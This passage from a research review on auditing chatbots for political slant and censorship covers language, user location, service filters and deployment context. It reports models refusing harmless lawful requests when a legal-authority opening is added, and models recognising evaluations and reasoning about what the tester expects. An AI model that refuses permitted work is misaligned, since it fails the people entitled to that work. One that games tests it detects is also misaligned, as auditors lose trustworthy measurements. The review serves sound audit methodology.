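The result is a correlation that legal caution could also explain. Countries that control the press also tend to punish critics, and a question in Turkmen almost certainly comes from someone with ties to Turkmenistan. A model trained on no state media could produce much the same graph if it softened its answers for users at risk. The pretraining experiment makes the training-text explanation more plausible, but no one has repeated it for Turkmen or Vietnamese.

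### The same tests on newer models

The models in the paper were old by the time it came out, so Waight and colleagues reran several of the studies on models current in spring 2026 and put the results on a companion website. Its *Model Audit* page covers nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. All nine gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. In the test across countries, Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers in the national language.

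Messing also reports that newer models recite state media phrases far more often, but part of that increase may come from changes in the test. According to the *Memorization Evidence* page, the newer models were told to continue the text without commentary and could write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words), four times the limit for the older models. A reply counts as a match if the phrase appears anywhere in it, so a longer reply has more chances to match.

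An auditor shouldn't rely on a language gap alone, since a model that strongly favours a country in both languages can show only a small gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer about China was more favourable than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. In English, it described China's political system with the official phrase "whole-process people's democracy".

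The *Cross-Model Audit* page corrects for this by comparing different models in the same language. It treats each model-language pair as a player in a tournament, in which the more favourable answer wins. A standard method called the Bradley-Terry model then gives each player a strength s, so that player i beats player j with probability s<sub>i</sub> / (s<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>j</sub>). On China, DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model, so it would win about 40 of every 41 comparisons with an average opponent.

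Chinese-language state media can't easily explain why DeepSeek's English answers are so much more favourable than other models'. The developer's choice of training text, its post-training or its legal duties are more likely reasons. This agrees with Pan and Xu, who found that the developer's country affected refusals more than the language of the question did.

The new audits also handle refusals differently. In the original paper, a refusal usually went to the judge like any other answer, whereas the replication drops a question if the model refused it in either language. This removes few questions for some models and many for others. In the cross-country test (see the *Cross-National Audit* page), GPT-5.5 refused 2.5% of the prompts and DeepSeek V4 Pro 33.6%.

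Dropping refusals makes sense when measuring stance. But if a model refuses to discuss a president's corruption in the national language and discusses it freely in English, the replication discards that question, although it may be the best evidence of caution in the test. Auditors should report the refusals in each language before discarding any.

### Political figures in six languages

Some earlier work compared more languages but had weaker controls. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Each model answered a plain request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then read that description and rated the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative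 to very positive.

The same models gave relatively pro-China ratings when asked in Chinese and ratings more critical of the West when asked in Russian. Their ratings in English, French and Spanish were similar. The differences between models from different regions generally resembled the differences between ratings in those regions' languages.

The title attributes the differences in answers to the models' creators, but differences between creators can't explain why one model answers differently in two languages. In the study's most striking comparison, Chinese models prompted in Chinese were more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and American models prompted in English to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Both the developer and the language changed, so this comparison can't show which mattered more. Comparing both groups in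 English, and then the American models in both languages, would separate the two effects.

In Buyl and colleagues' study, each model rated its own text, so it may have written the same description in two languages and judged one more harshly. They subtracted each language's average rating, which corrects for general warmth or harshness in a language but not for a harsher standard applied to particular politicians. Waight and colleagues avoided this problem by using blind comparisons.

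The study appeared in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*). The preprint's results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Simplified and Traditional Chinese

One way to avoid translation problems is to keep the language and change only the characters. People in mainland China write Chinese in Simplified characters, while people in Taiwan and Hong Kong mostly use Traditional ones. Computers store the two as different symbols, so a model can tell them apart even when the sentences are otherwise identical.

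Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) used this method in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, a study supported by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. They asked seven Western models to "tell me about" 582 terms from Chinese blocklists, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects. As a control, they asked about 491 nouns with no political meaning. They gave each model every prompt ten times in each set of characters.

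The answers could be very different. When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified characters, ChatGPT described their language, farming and festivals, then mentioned "some tense relations" with Han people. When asked in Traditional characters, it described surveillance, concentration camps and genocide.

Refusals showed no such pattern.

| Model | Refusals, Traditional | Refusals, Simplified |
|---|---|---|
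| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4,392 | 2,665 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2,182 | 2,019 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1,511 | 1,078 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 677 | 905 |
| GPT-4o | 524 | 726 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 282 | 220 |
| Llama 3.2 | 267 | 237 |

If these models refused out of caution about users in mainland China, they should have refused more often when questions were in Simplified characters. Only GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The paper's text mentions only GPT-4o as an exception, but its table shows both. However, sexual subjects produced more refusals than any other category, so the totals are weak evidence about politics.

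Ahmed and colleagues count a significant difference in refusals in either direction as possible evidence of "censorship bias". This criterion is too broad, because a model that refuses more often in Traditional characters is behaving unevenly, but not in the way you would expect from Chinese censorship.

The content of the answers is better evidence. Four of the seven models gave significantly less opinionated answers to sensitive prompts in Simplified characters. Two of them, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, also showed a difference on the neutral nouns, so the evidence is clearest for GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which differed only on the sensitive prompts.

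The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish text resembling Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, from text resembling Chinese Wikipedia. It correctly labelled 91% of a separate set of news articles. Four models wrote more "censored" text in Simplified characters, and three of them showed no such difference for the neutral nouns. The classifier labelled many of the Claude models' Traditional answers as censored, but almost none of their Simplified ones.

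Sorting models by whether the control was significant is a rough method. A better test would be whether the gap on sensitive subjects is larger than the gap on neutral nouns, because a model that shows a gap on neutral nouns can still react to politics.

Comparing answers to questions in Simplified and Traditional characters holds grammar and vocabulary nearly constant, which comparing Chinese with English cannot do. But it changes the likely user. Simplified characters suggest a user in mainland China, where criticizing the government is dangerous, and they also steer the model towards mainland text. Both effects would make the answers blander. The characters are also an imperfect guide to a user's legal risk, since Singaporeans write in Simplified characters and Hong Kong, where most people use Traditional ones, has had a national security law since 2020.

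In a second part of the experiment, the researchers wrote the prompts in English and asked for answers in either Simplified or Traditional characters. Answers in Simplified characters were still less opinionated for six of the seven models, although both Gemini models also showed a difference on the neutral nouns. An English prompt is a weaker sign of a user in mainland China, so the result slightly favours training text as the explanation. But a request for Simplified characters is still a clue to who will read the answer.

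The choice between Simplified and Traditional characters can also affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to censorship. Lyu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Bias*, tested 11 models on two tasks. Most models favoured mainland terms when naming objects that have different names in mainland China and Taiwan, but favoured names in Traditional characters when choosing whom to hire from a list. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the causes include the amount of training text and how models split the characters into tokens.

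A model's ability can also differ between scripts. When Ahmed and colleagues asked in English for an answer in Traditional Chinese characters, Llama 3.2 failed to comply 975 times, often spelling out the Chinese in Latin letters, compared with only 22 failures for Simplified characters.

Auditors can usefully extend a comparison of Simplified and Traditional Chinese by adding English and a model from a Chinese developer. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) does this by putting questions to DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini-high in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. Auditors can then check whether the gap between the two models' answers is the same in all three.

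### The Taiwan benchmark

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, by the Taiwanese legislator Ju-Chun Ko, shows that a comparison of languages can easily go wrong. In February 2026, Ko put ten questions about Taiwan's status to 17 models in English and in Traditional Chinese. Ko wrote the Chinese questions first and then English equivalents, and two bilingual researchers translated them back to check that they matched.

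The scoring is less suitable for separating caution from ideological alignment. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge the sovereignty of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and avoid several phrases associated with Beijing, such as "One China principle". A refusal, a pro-Beijing answer and an accurate summary of both sides' claims could therefore all fail. Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, partly because it called Taiwan an inalienable part of China and partly because the service returned error messages. An auditor would want to count the pro-Beijing answers separately from the errors.

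Ko reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias. But in Ko's table, five models passed and failed the same questions in both languages, so at most 12 showed any difference. Llama 3.3, for example, passed the same nine questions in each language.

The most surprising claim concerns DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and only one in English. Ko suggests that the developer may have tuned the English answers to spread Beijing's position abroad, while admitting that this is speculative. Only this model's difference was statistically significant, and even that depends on the test. Ko used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the two languages gave different results:

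χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Four questions passed only in Chinese (b = 4) and none passed only in English (c = 0), so χ² = 4 and p = 0.046. The χ² test is an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. The exact p-value is the chance that four fair coin tosses all land the same way, 2 × (1/2)<sup>4</sup> = 0.125, which is not significant.

A simpler explanation than foreign propaganda is that the Chinese questions used Traditional characters, as Taiwan does, so the model may have drawn on Taiwanese text or responded as if the user were Taiwanese. Ko did not test Simplified characters and lists this as a limitation. If DeepSeek Chat scored as badly in Simplified Chinese as in English, Traditional Chinese would be the exception, and there would be no reason to suspect special treatment of English speakers.

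### A protocol for comparing languages

These studies suggest a procedure that most auditors could follow.

1. **Check the translation in both directions.** One translator puts the questions into the second language, and another, who hasn't seen the originals, translates them back. The auditor then compares the two versions for bluntness as well as meaning.
2. **Ask native speakers to review the questions.** Back-translation misses loaded names. A Spanish question about the "Malvinas" comes back correctly as "Falklands", but the choice of name can suggest a side. Reviewers should come from the place concerned, and from more than one side of the dispute if possible.
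3. **Include non-political questions in each language.** Suppose a model refuses 30% of political questions in Chinese and 12% in English, but also refuses 8% of everyday questions in Chinese and 2% in English. The gap specific to politics is (30 − 12) − (8 − 2) = 12 percentage points, not 18.
4. **Add a third language unrelated to the dispute.** For Taiwan, Spanish would do, since models have read plenty of it. Japanese would not, because the slant that Waight and colleagues gave Llama spread to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.
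5. **Judge the answers blind and in one language.** It is best to do this twice, with all the answers first in English and then in the other language, in case translation changes their tone.
6. **Turn off web search.** FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that state media is usually free to read while many Western newspapers charge or block AI companies. A chatbot with search may therefore cite state media that its training never included.

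The third language mainly helps explain why the answers differ. If the Spanish answers resemble the English ones and only the Chinese ones differ, the cause is something particular to Chinese, such as its training text or the kind of user the model infers from the language. If the Spanish answers differ from the English ones as much as the Chinese ones do, uneven safety training or weak language ability is more likely.

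The auditor can name the user's location in the prompt to separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the likely user. Answers to a question in Simplified characters draw on much the same text whether the student asking is in Vancouver or Shanghai, but the student in Vancouver runs much less legal risk. If both students get the same bland answer, training text is the better explanation. If only the student in Shanghai gets a bland answer, the model is probably responding to the user's situation.

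## Varying the user's location and the deployment context

A provider has to obey Thai law when it serves users in Thailand, but usually not when it serves users in Australia. If legal compliance explains a refusal, moving the user to Australia should make the refusal less common. A slant trained into the model should persist, because the model's parameters are the same in both countries. The best questions for this test are legally coded differently in the two countries, like the flyer against the Thai king, which is coded "refusal required" in Bangkok and "no restriction" in Brisbane.

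If the answers differ between countries, the provider may have adapted its service to local rules. Matching answers are ambiguous, because many providers find it simpler to run one system worldwide. Lantern (2026), a digest of research on internet censorship, lists tests in which Chinese chatbots blocked questions identically for users in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese rules could have caused that blocking even though none of the users were in mainland China.

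The model also may not have the user's location. The provider can estimate it from the network address, but the model receives that estimate only if the provider adds it to the prompt. A model trained to be careful about Thai law might therefore give the same answer in Bangkok and Brisbane unless the prompt states where the user is. Researchers can send requests from different countries to check whether the service responds differently by location, and name a country in the prompt to check whether the model itself does.

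### Fifteen models and twelve countries

Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested both location and language in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*. They collected 1,118 statements and questions about politics, religion, sexuality, hate speech and other dangerous subjects, such as bomb-making. About half were political. They translated the collection into 13 languages, counting Simplified and Traditional Chinese separately.

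The researchers queried eight models on the providers' servers, using virtual private networks (VPNs) to make the requests appear to come from 12 countries. They also ran eight models on their own servers in Germany. DeepSeek V3 was in both groups, so the total was 15 models. The researchers used up to 20 statements for each country and subject, and collected just over 700,000 responses.

They call a response "moderated" if the model refuses, evades the question, buries the answer in warnings or gives false information. The label even covers a reply in which Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society, so the moderation rates include behaviour that has nothing to do with legal caution.

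The Russian address had the highest moderation rate, at 33.0%, compared with an average of 29.8%. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that regulation, culture or infrastructure could explain the difference. But several companies don't serve every country, so the researchers couldn't test the same models from every location.

| Location of the address | Models available |
|---|---|
| Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey, United States | All eight |
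| China | DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Russia | DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Grok 2 |
| Cuba, Iran | DeepSeek V3 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest moderation rate (38.4%) and GPT-4.1 had the lowest (20.6%). The Russian average therefore includes the strictest model and leaves out the most lenient one, which could give Russia the highest average even if no model reacted to location. The models also moderated political statements about 15% less than average from the Russian address, the opposite of what Russia's speech laws would suggest.

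A fairer comparison would use only the eight countries where every model was available, or only DeepSeek in all 12. The responses are public, so another researcher could do this fairly easily.

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the main example of a single model whose behavior changed with the user's location. Its moderation rate for statements about German politics was over 50% when accessed from India, about 35% from Germany and about 29% from Brazil. A different mix of models can't explain this, and territorial law can't either, since it is hard to think of an Indian law that would make Google more careful about German politics.

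The difference may also be smaller than it looks. Lipphardt and colleagues sent each request only once, and they took this example from the combinations of country and subject with the most moderation. Each rate comes from 20 statements in various languages, and half of those statements were drawn at random and may have differed between places.

A VPN can affect results too. *Where You Are Changes What You Get* (2026) compared VPN connections with machines that were physically in five countries. Of 1,157 websites, 713 behaved significantly differently over the VPN in at least one country. Chatbots are not ordinary websites, but a machine in the country is still the safer choice. Home internet addresses are a cheaper compromise. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) used such addresses in five European countries and ran its automated tests in parallel, so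 that changes over time would not look like differences between countries.

### Larger differences by language and developer

Lipphardt and colleagues sent the statements in every language from every available location, so the effects of language and location can be separated. Moderation ranged from 22.4% in Portuguese to 33.8% in Zulu, a gap of 11 percentage points, while the location with the most moderation was only 3 points above the average. The paper's abstract describes differences of up to 60% "across locations", but its example compares answers in German with answers in Zulu, averaged over all locations.

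The Zulu result probably has little to do with law. The researchers suggest that models respond cautiously in Zulu because they were trained on so little Zulu text. German had the highest rate of outright refusals (13.3%), which the researchers link to stricter content rules in German-speaking regions. That explanation seems doubtful, because Germany has the best internet freedom score of the 12 countries. If strict rules were the reason, Persian and Russian should have had more refusals than German.

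The developer mattered more than location or language for topics about China. DeepSeek's own service moderated 47.2% of its responses to the Chinese statements, compared with 20.4% for the other online models. On the researchers' servers in Germany, the three Chinese models moderated 36% and the others 22.3%.

That last comparison comes closest to the territorial test. China's Interim Measures did not apply to a German institute running models for its own research, yet a gap of nearly 14 points remained. Either a trained slant or pre-release training to satisfy Chinese regulators would produce this gap.

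DeepSeek's online version also moderated more than its offline version, with rates of 41.4% and about 24% for Chinese religious subjects. The abstract reports the opposite for DeepSeek overall, but the detailed results contradict it. Something besides the model's parameters, such as extra software or different settings, therefore seems to have influenced the online answers.

### Telling the model where it is

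The language of a question can lead a model to assume a particular country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short prompts about subjects such as unemployment insurance, without naming a country. When they instructed the models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the 420 responses in English assumed American rules and 53.3% of the 420 in Chinese assumed Chinese rules. The direction was the same in all seven models. An auditor who wants to separate location from language should therefore name the place in every version of the question.

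Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, did this in an audit that Ozerov (2026) describes in *How pro-China are Chinese models?* The company asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of sensitive questions about China, some about facts and others about opinions or values. The models answered in their own words.

Vals AI scored the answers from −1 to +1 for "pro-China lean". An answer has this lean if it does any of the following:

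- supports the Chinese government's own account of a subject;
- describes that government in a way that looks favourable "from a Western liberal-democratic perspective"; or
- takes the side of government authority on a question of values.

The second criterion is openly based on a political viewpoint. This is acceptable for comparing models with each other, but a score of zero isn't neutral in any wider sense. The other criteria can also mislead. An answer that China has greatly reduced extreme poverty agrees with the official position, but it is also true. A model that favours strong government in every country would also count as pro-China. Scoring the three criteria separately and asking the same value questions about other countries would show which criterion produces a high score.

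Scores also depend on how refusals are counted. Readers of Vals AI's charts can count a refusal as 0, count it as +1 or leave it out. If a model gives 50 favourable answers, 10 critical ones and 40 refusals, its score is 0.4 when refusals count as 0, 0.67 when they are left out and 0.8 when they count as +1. Counting refusals as +1 treats caution as agreement with Beijing, so it is unsuitable for telling caution from ideological alignment.

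Vals AI added a system prompt stating that the model was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia or Taiwan. It also ran the test with no location stated for the company, and without the added prompt. The models tested included GPT-6 Luna, Grok 4.7, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. Naming the United States generally reduced the pro-China lean. Some models were more favourable to China when the company was in mainland China than when it was in the United States.

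The provider and its legal duties stayed the same, and the models couldn't check whether the added sentence was true. Those duties therefore can't explain the change, and neither can a slant that is the same in every context. The models may have been cautious on behalf of a company in China or taken the perspective they expected a Chinese company to want.

The Russian and Taiwanese versions can help separate these explanations. Russian law doesn't generally punish criticism of Beijing, so a model that softens its criticism of China for a Russian company is probably adapting to political sympathies more than to legal risk. Taiwan is mostly Chinese-speaking but has no law against criticising the Chinese government. If a model softens its answers for mainland China but not for Taiwan, the softening probably doesn't come from a general association with Chinese speakers.

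Lipphardt and colleagues also added a location to the prompt, but only for Qwen 2.5, and found no significant change in its moderation rate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Vals AI's result, because Qwen 2.5 is an older model and a model can change which side it takes without refusing or evading more often.

Vals AI also asked its questions in English, Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese, Russian and Spanish. Most models, Chinese and American, were more favourable to China in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, which agrees with Waight and colleagues' results. The differences were much larger in the Chinese models. Answers in Simplified Chinese were also slightly more favourable than those in Traditional Chinese.

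### Answer formats and agent software

The effect of Simplified characters was much stronger when Vals AI used multiple-choice questions. Forcing the models to answer yes or no also changed the results, sometimes substantially. In that format, the models more often identified the question as a test and reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

Models' ability to notice that they are being tested is a growing problem for any audit that relies on yes-or-no questions, including the opinion part of the Oversight Board's test. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing a test to noticing nearly as often as American models. A system prompt that names a country could look like part of a test, especially if a question about Tiananmen follows it. Auditors can reduce the risk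 by placing the location among ordinary details about the company and by reading the model's reasoning where the provider shows it.

Vals AI then ran Chinese models inside two programs for coding agents, Pi and DeepSeek's own. Such programs give a model tools and instructions for carrying out tasks in several steps. The models typically refused less, endorsed official positions less often and had a lower pro-China lean, although the law had again stayed the same. This may be because developers trained the models' political behaviour mainly in ordinary conversations, and this behaviour weakens when the context looks different. Or the agent software's instructions may suggest a different kind of user, which an auditor could test by writing the same instructions in Chinese.

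Further training by other developers also reduced the pro-China lean in some versions of Alibaba's Qwen, though the original lean sometimes returned.

Political framing also appeared in tasks that didn't ask for an opinion. Some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. US law doesn't require OpenAI to use such terms, so they seem more likely to come from imitating training data than from legal compliance.

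### Endorsement instead of refusal

DeepSeek's latest model refused many of Vals AI's political questions, but the other recent Chinese models rarely did. They often endorsed official Chinese positions instead, with some exceptions. For example, when asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash said yes and cited the United Nations and human rights organisations.

Caution explains refusal better than it explains endorsement, since a cautious model could stay neutral or say nothing. But endorsement could still have a legal cause, because Chinese law prescribes an ideology.

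Other audits have found more refusals. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports on tests by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. Seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western chatbots, mainly because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. NewsGuard tested finished chatbots, whose service filters may block questions that the underlying models would answer.

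The task also affects how a model responds. Kimi K3 is one of the recent models in Vals AI's audit, yet it wrote few of the requested posts criticising China in *InfoOps Bench*. It may answer a question about a subject but refuse to write a post about it.

Models developed outside China can also refuse often. In Waight and colleagues' *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 22.5% of the political prompts in at least one language, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8%.

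### A legal cue without the politics

Naming China in a prompt suggests an audience and a political outlook as well as a set of laws. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested a legal cue without a political one. The researchers were interested in courts and lawyers who run small models on their own computers to keep cases confidential.

The researchers gave four small open-weight models 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, 200 from each of five categories, including violence, sex and illegal activity. They then repeated the requests with an opening that presented the user as a defence lawyer or as legal counsel for a national supreme court. All the models ran locally, so no provider's filter could affect the answers. The table gives the refusal rates in English.

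| Model | No opening | Defence lawyer | Supreme court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.7% | 15.2% | 21.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 5.6% | 14.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2.2% | 3.8% | 2.6% |

The supreme-court opening roughly doubled refusals in three of the models and made little difference to Qwen 3. Some effects were larger in other languages. For example, Apertus's refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1% in French but only from 1.9% to 3.5% in German.

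Kucherenko and colleagues also asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss criminal judgments. In English, Llama refused 18.8% of the paragraphs without the supreme-court opening and 69.0% with it. Gemma and Qwen refused almost none in either condition.

This is direct evidence that a legal cue alone can make a model cautious about lawful work. The requests were harmless in both conditions, which differed only in the opening. The result also does not depend on a slant for or against any government.

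It is less clear whether the models became cautious because the opening signalled a legal risk or because its claim of authority resembled an attempt to get around their safety training. Kucherenko and colleagues cite a cybersecurity study in which stating that the user had authorisation also increased refusals, which suggests that the effect isn't specific to law. Paraphrased openings still raised refusals, so the exact wording isn't the reason. But the experiment had no comparable opening for another profession, such as "I am a surgeon at a national hospital". If that sentence raised refusals just as much, the legal setting would matter less than the claim of authority.

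The models were also small, and larger commercial ones may react differently. An auditor could adapt the experiment by asking the same political questions with a legal opening, with a medical opening and with no opening.

### Changing one condition at a time

A real user in Bangkok usually has a Thai network address and a Thai account, and may also mention living in Thailand or being Thai. If an auditor changes all of these together, the result can't show which of them the service or the model reacted to.

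| Condition | How to change it | What a change in the answers suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Send the request from a machine or home connection in another country | The provider adapts its service to the place |
| Account region | Use accounts registered and billed in different countries | The provider applies rules according to the account |
| Stated location | Add a sentence such as "I live in Bangkok" | The model reacts to local law, danger or the expected local view |
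| User identity | Add a sentence such as "I am a Thai citizen" | The model reacts to the user's exposure or presumed opinions |

Testing every combination of the four conditions for two countries would take 16 versions of each question, but a smaller plan needs only six. The auditor starts with an Australian address and account and no personal details, then changes each condition on its own, and finally changes all four together. If only the last version produces a different answer, the service may require several signals before it treats someone as a user in Thailand.

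Each added sentence also needs a control. "I live in Wellington" would show whether mentioning any home city affects the answer, and "I am a Canadian citizen" would do the same for nationality. Identity and location need separate tests because they can carry separate risks. For example, a Thai citizen in Brisbane may face more risk under Thai law than an Australian neighbour does.

The auditor should record regional service-unavailable messages separately from refusals. Otherwise, a company that doesn't operate in Iran would appear to refuse every question sent from there.

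Results from a programming interface (API) may not apply to the chatbot that most people use. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chatbot interface. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API, and changing the API's settings or adding published copies of the chatbots' system prompts didn't reliably remove the gap. The tests weren't about politics, but they suggest that an auditor who wants to know what ordinary users see should test the chatbot itself.

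Their controls are also useful for a location audit. Wang and colleagues used accounts with the same subscription level, turned off memory and personalisation, and opened a new chat for every question. They rotated the tests among several accounts and submitted matching requests within seconds of each other. They turned off web search where they could and asked Gemini not to use it. They also sent all requests from one network. A location audit would do the same, except in the test that varies the network address.

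## Finding where the answer is withheld

When a chatbot apologises instead of answering a question about Tiananmen Square, the model itself may have refused, or a service filter may have blocked the question or deleted the answer. The user may see much the same apology in all three cases.

An auditor needs to know why an answer is missing, because different people control each part of the system. A filter outside the model reflects the provider's policy, and the provider can change it overnight or switch it off for a single country. A refusal that persists when someone downloads the model and runs it privately comes from training and stays with the model wherever it is used. If the model never learned a fact, the omission may not be deliberate.

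Knowing where an answer is withheld still doesn't show why, since legal duty, legal caution and general risk aversion can each lead a company to install a filter or train a model to refuse. Even when a model doesn't know the answer, the cause can be political, because censors may have altered or removed some of the text it was trained on. Ahmed and colleagues call this effect "censorship bias".

### Filters in five Chinese services

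Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of such filters in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Moonshot's Kimi and Alibaba's Qwen. They asked each question five times in each of three languages (English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese), with web search available. They also recorded the data each service sent to their browser, which often contained more than the screen showed.

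For example, when asked who the leader of China is, Qwen's model correctly named Xi Jinping. The service then replaced the answer with a warning about inappropriate content, which neither ignorance nor a trained refusal by the model can explain.

The services blocked answers at three stages. Some blocks came before any search or answer began. Others came during or after the web search but before the answer, most often on Kimi. The rest interrupted or removed an answer the model was already writing.

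| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Most common stage |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 (78%) | Answer (79% of its blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Answer (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Answer (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Question (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Question (89%) |

All five companies operate under the same Chinese rules, so the rules alone can't explain why Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. But these counts leave out refusals and slanted answers that come from the model itself, so Doubao isn't necessarily more open.

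The services blocked questions much more consistently than answers. If DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five attempts. Counting each service and language separately, 349 questions led to a blocked answer at least once, but only 29 did so every time. (In one sentence, Ablove and colleagues attribute 143 question blocks to DeepSeek, but that appears to be its number of answer blocks, since 143 is 62% of DeepSeek's 230 blocks.)

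This difference makes sense if the filters look for particular content, because the question stays the same while the model words its answer differently each time. DeepSeek blocked its answer about China's leader in at least four of five attempts in every language, probably because a correct answer has to contain Xi's name. An auditor who asks each question once will therefore measure question filters fairly well and answer filters badly. If a filter removes two answers in five, the auditor will miss it 60% of the time.

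The screen alone can also mislead an auditor. Baidu-Chat sometimes sent a complete answer to the browser but displayed only a word or two, which could look like an omission by the model. Doubao's filter produced an apology that looked like an ordinary reply.

Web search may also affect the results. DeepSeek answered 22% of the questions where it completed a search and 88% of those where it skipped searching. Search results may introduce names that trigger the filter, but DeepSeek controlled when it searched and may have searched more often for sensitive questions.

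Ablove and colleagues also noticed 57 short refusals that the models wrote themselves. These appeared irregularly, in about three out of five attempts on average for the questions affected. Slanted answers were also irregular. In one of five attempts, Qwen described the dismissal of Foreign Minister Qin Gang as a normal rotation of officials, but in the other four it mentioned reports of an extramarital affair.

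The researchers conclude that training was too unreliable to satisfy Chinese rules without filters. That seems right for these models, since under the filing standard a model should refuse at least 95% of forbidden questions. But the filters also hide trained refusals, because they block questions before the model receives them.

### The same blocks abroad

In February 2025, a few weeks before the main test, Ablove and colleagues tested the five services on public networks in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all three places. Baidu-Chat, which seldom blocked at the question stage, stopped 14 questions at the search stage in each place. They ran the main test from the United States, and in their conference slides they describe the result as Chinese censorship "exported abroad".

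A company that withheld answers only where China's Interim Measures applied would have no reason to block a question asked from Seoul. The blocking was the same there, which is evidence against that explanation but leaves several others.

A company might withhold an answer abroad simply because running a single system worldwide costs less. It might also fear trouble at home over an answer it gave abroad, which would be legal caution, or be obeying other Chinese laws that bind it wherever its customers are. It may also agree with the government's views, though the location test provides no evidence of that.

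Cost is a weaker explanation for using the same political filter everywhere if a company already adapts its service to each country. Ablove and colleagues cite a 2016 study of WeChat, which applied one censorship policy in China and another internationally, so separate policies are technically possible. An auditor could check whether a chatbot provider varies other content rules by country while keeping the political filter the same.

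The question-stage filters of Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao also blocked exactly the same questions in Simplified and Traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. A filter aimed only at people in mainland China would probably have been stricter in Simplified characters. But the paper reports no tests from mainland China, so the services may have been stricter there.

### Answers that disappear

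Some filters still worked this way in November 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a question put to DeepSeek in Spanish about the removal of feminist content and users from Chinese social networks such as Weibo. The screen showed the model's reasoning as it found 29 search results, opened five pages and began summarising them. The displayed reasoning included a note that the Chinese regulator's campaigns target the promotion of "extreme feminism". Then a single line replaced all the text: "Sorry, that is beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else."

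AIthropology Lab checked the information and found it accurate. The test covered six questions and nine models on a single night, and text disappeared only twice, so it can't show how common this is. But one well-recorded case is enough to show that the model was answering when something else removed the text.

Reporters Without Borders saw the same thing when it asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates. According to *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the list disappeared as soon as DeepSeek wrote the first letters of Liu Xiaobo's name.

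The wording of an apology can help show whether the service blocked the answer or the model was trained to refuse. Ablove and colleagues list almost the same "beyond my current scope" message among the notices that services show when they block something. DeepSeek's trained refusals used a different sentence, describing the model as "designed to provide helpful and harmless responses". The downloadable R1 produces that sentence too. Companies can change their wording at any time, so an auditor should confirm the match on each version.

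### One model in three places

The best way to separate the effects of filters from those of training is to run the same model on its developer's own service, on another company's cloud and on a private computer. Two results described earlier suggest that part of DeepSeek's withholding comes from its own service. A copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not diverge from Western models on China-sensitive questions, and Lipphardt and colleagues found more moderation on DeepSeek's service than on their own servers.

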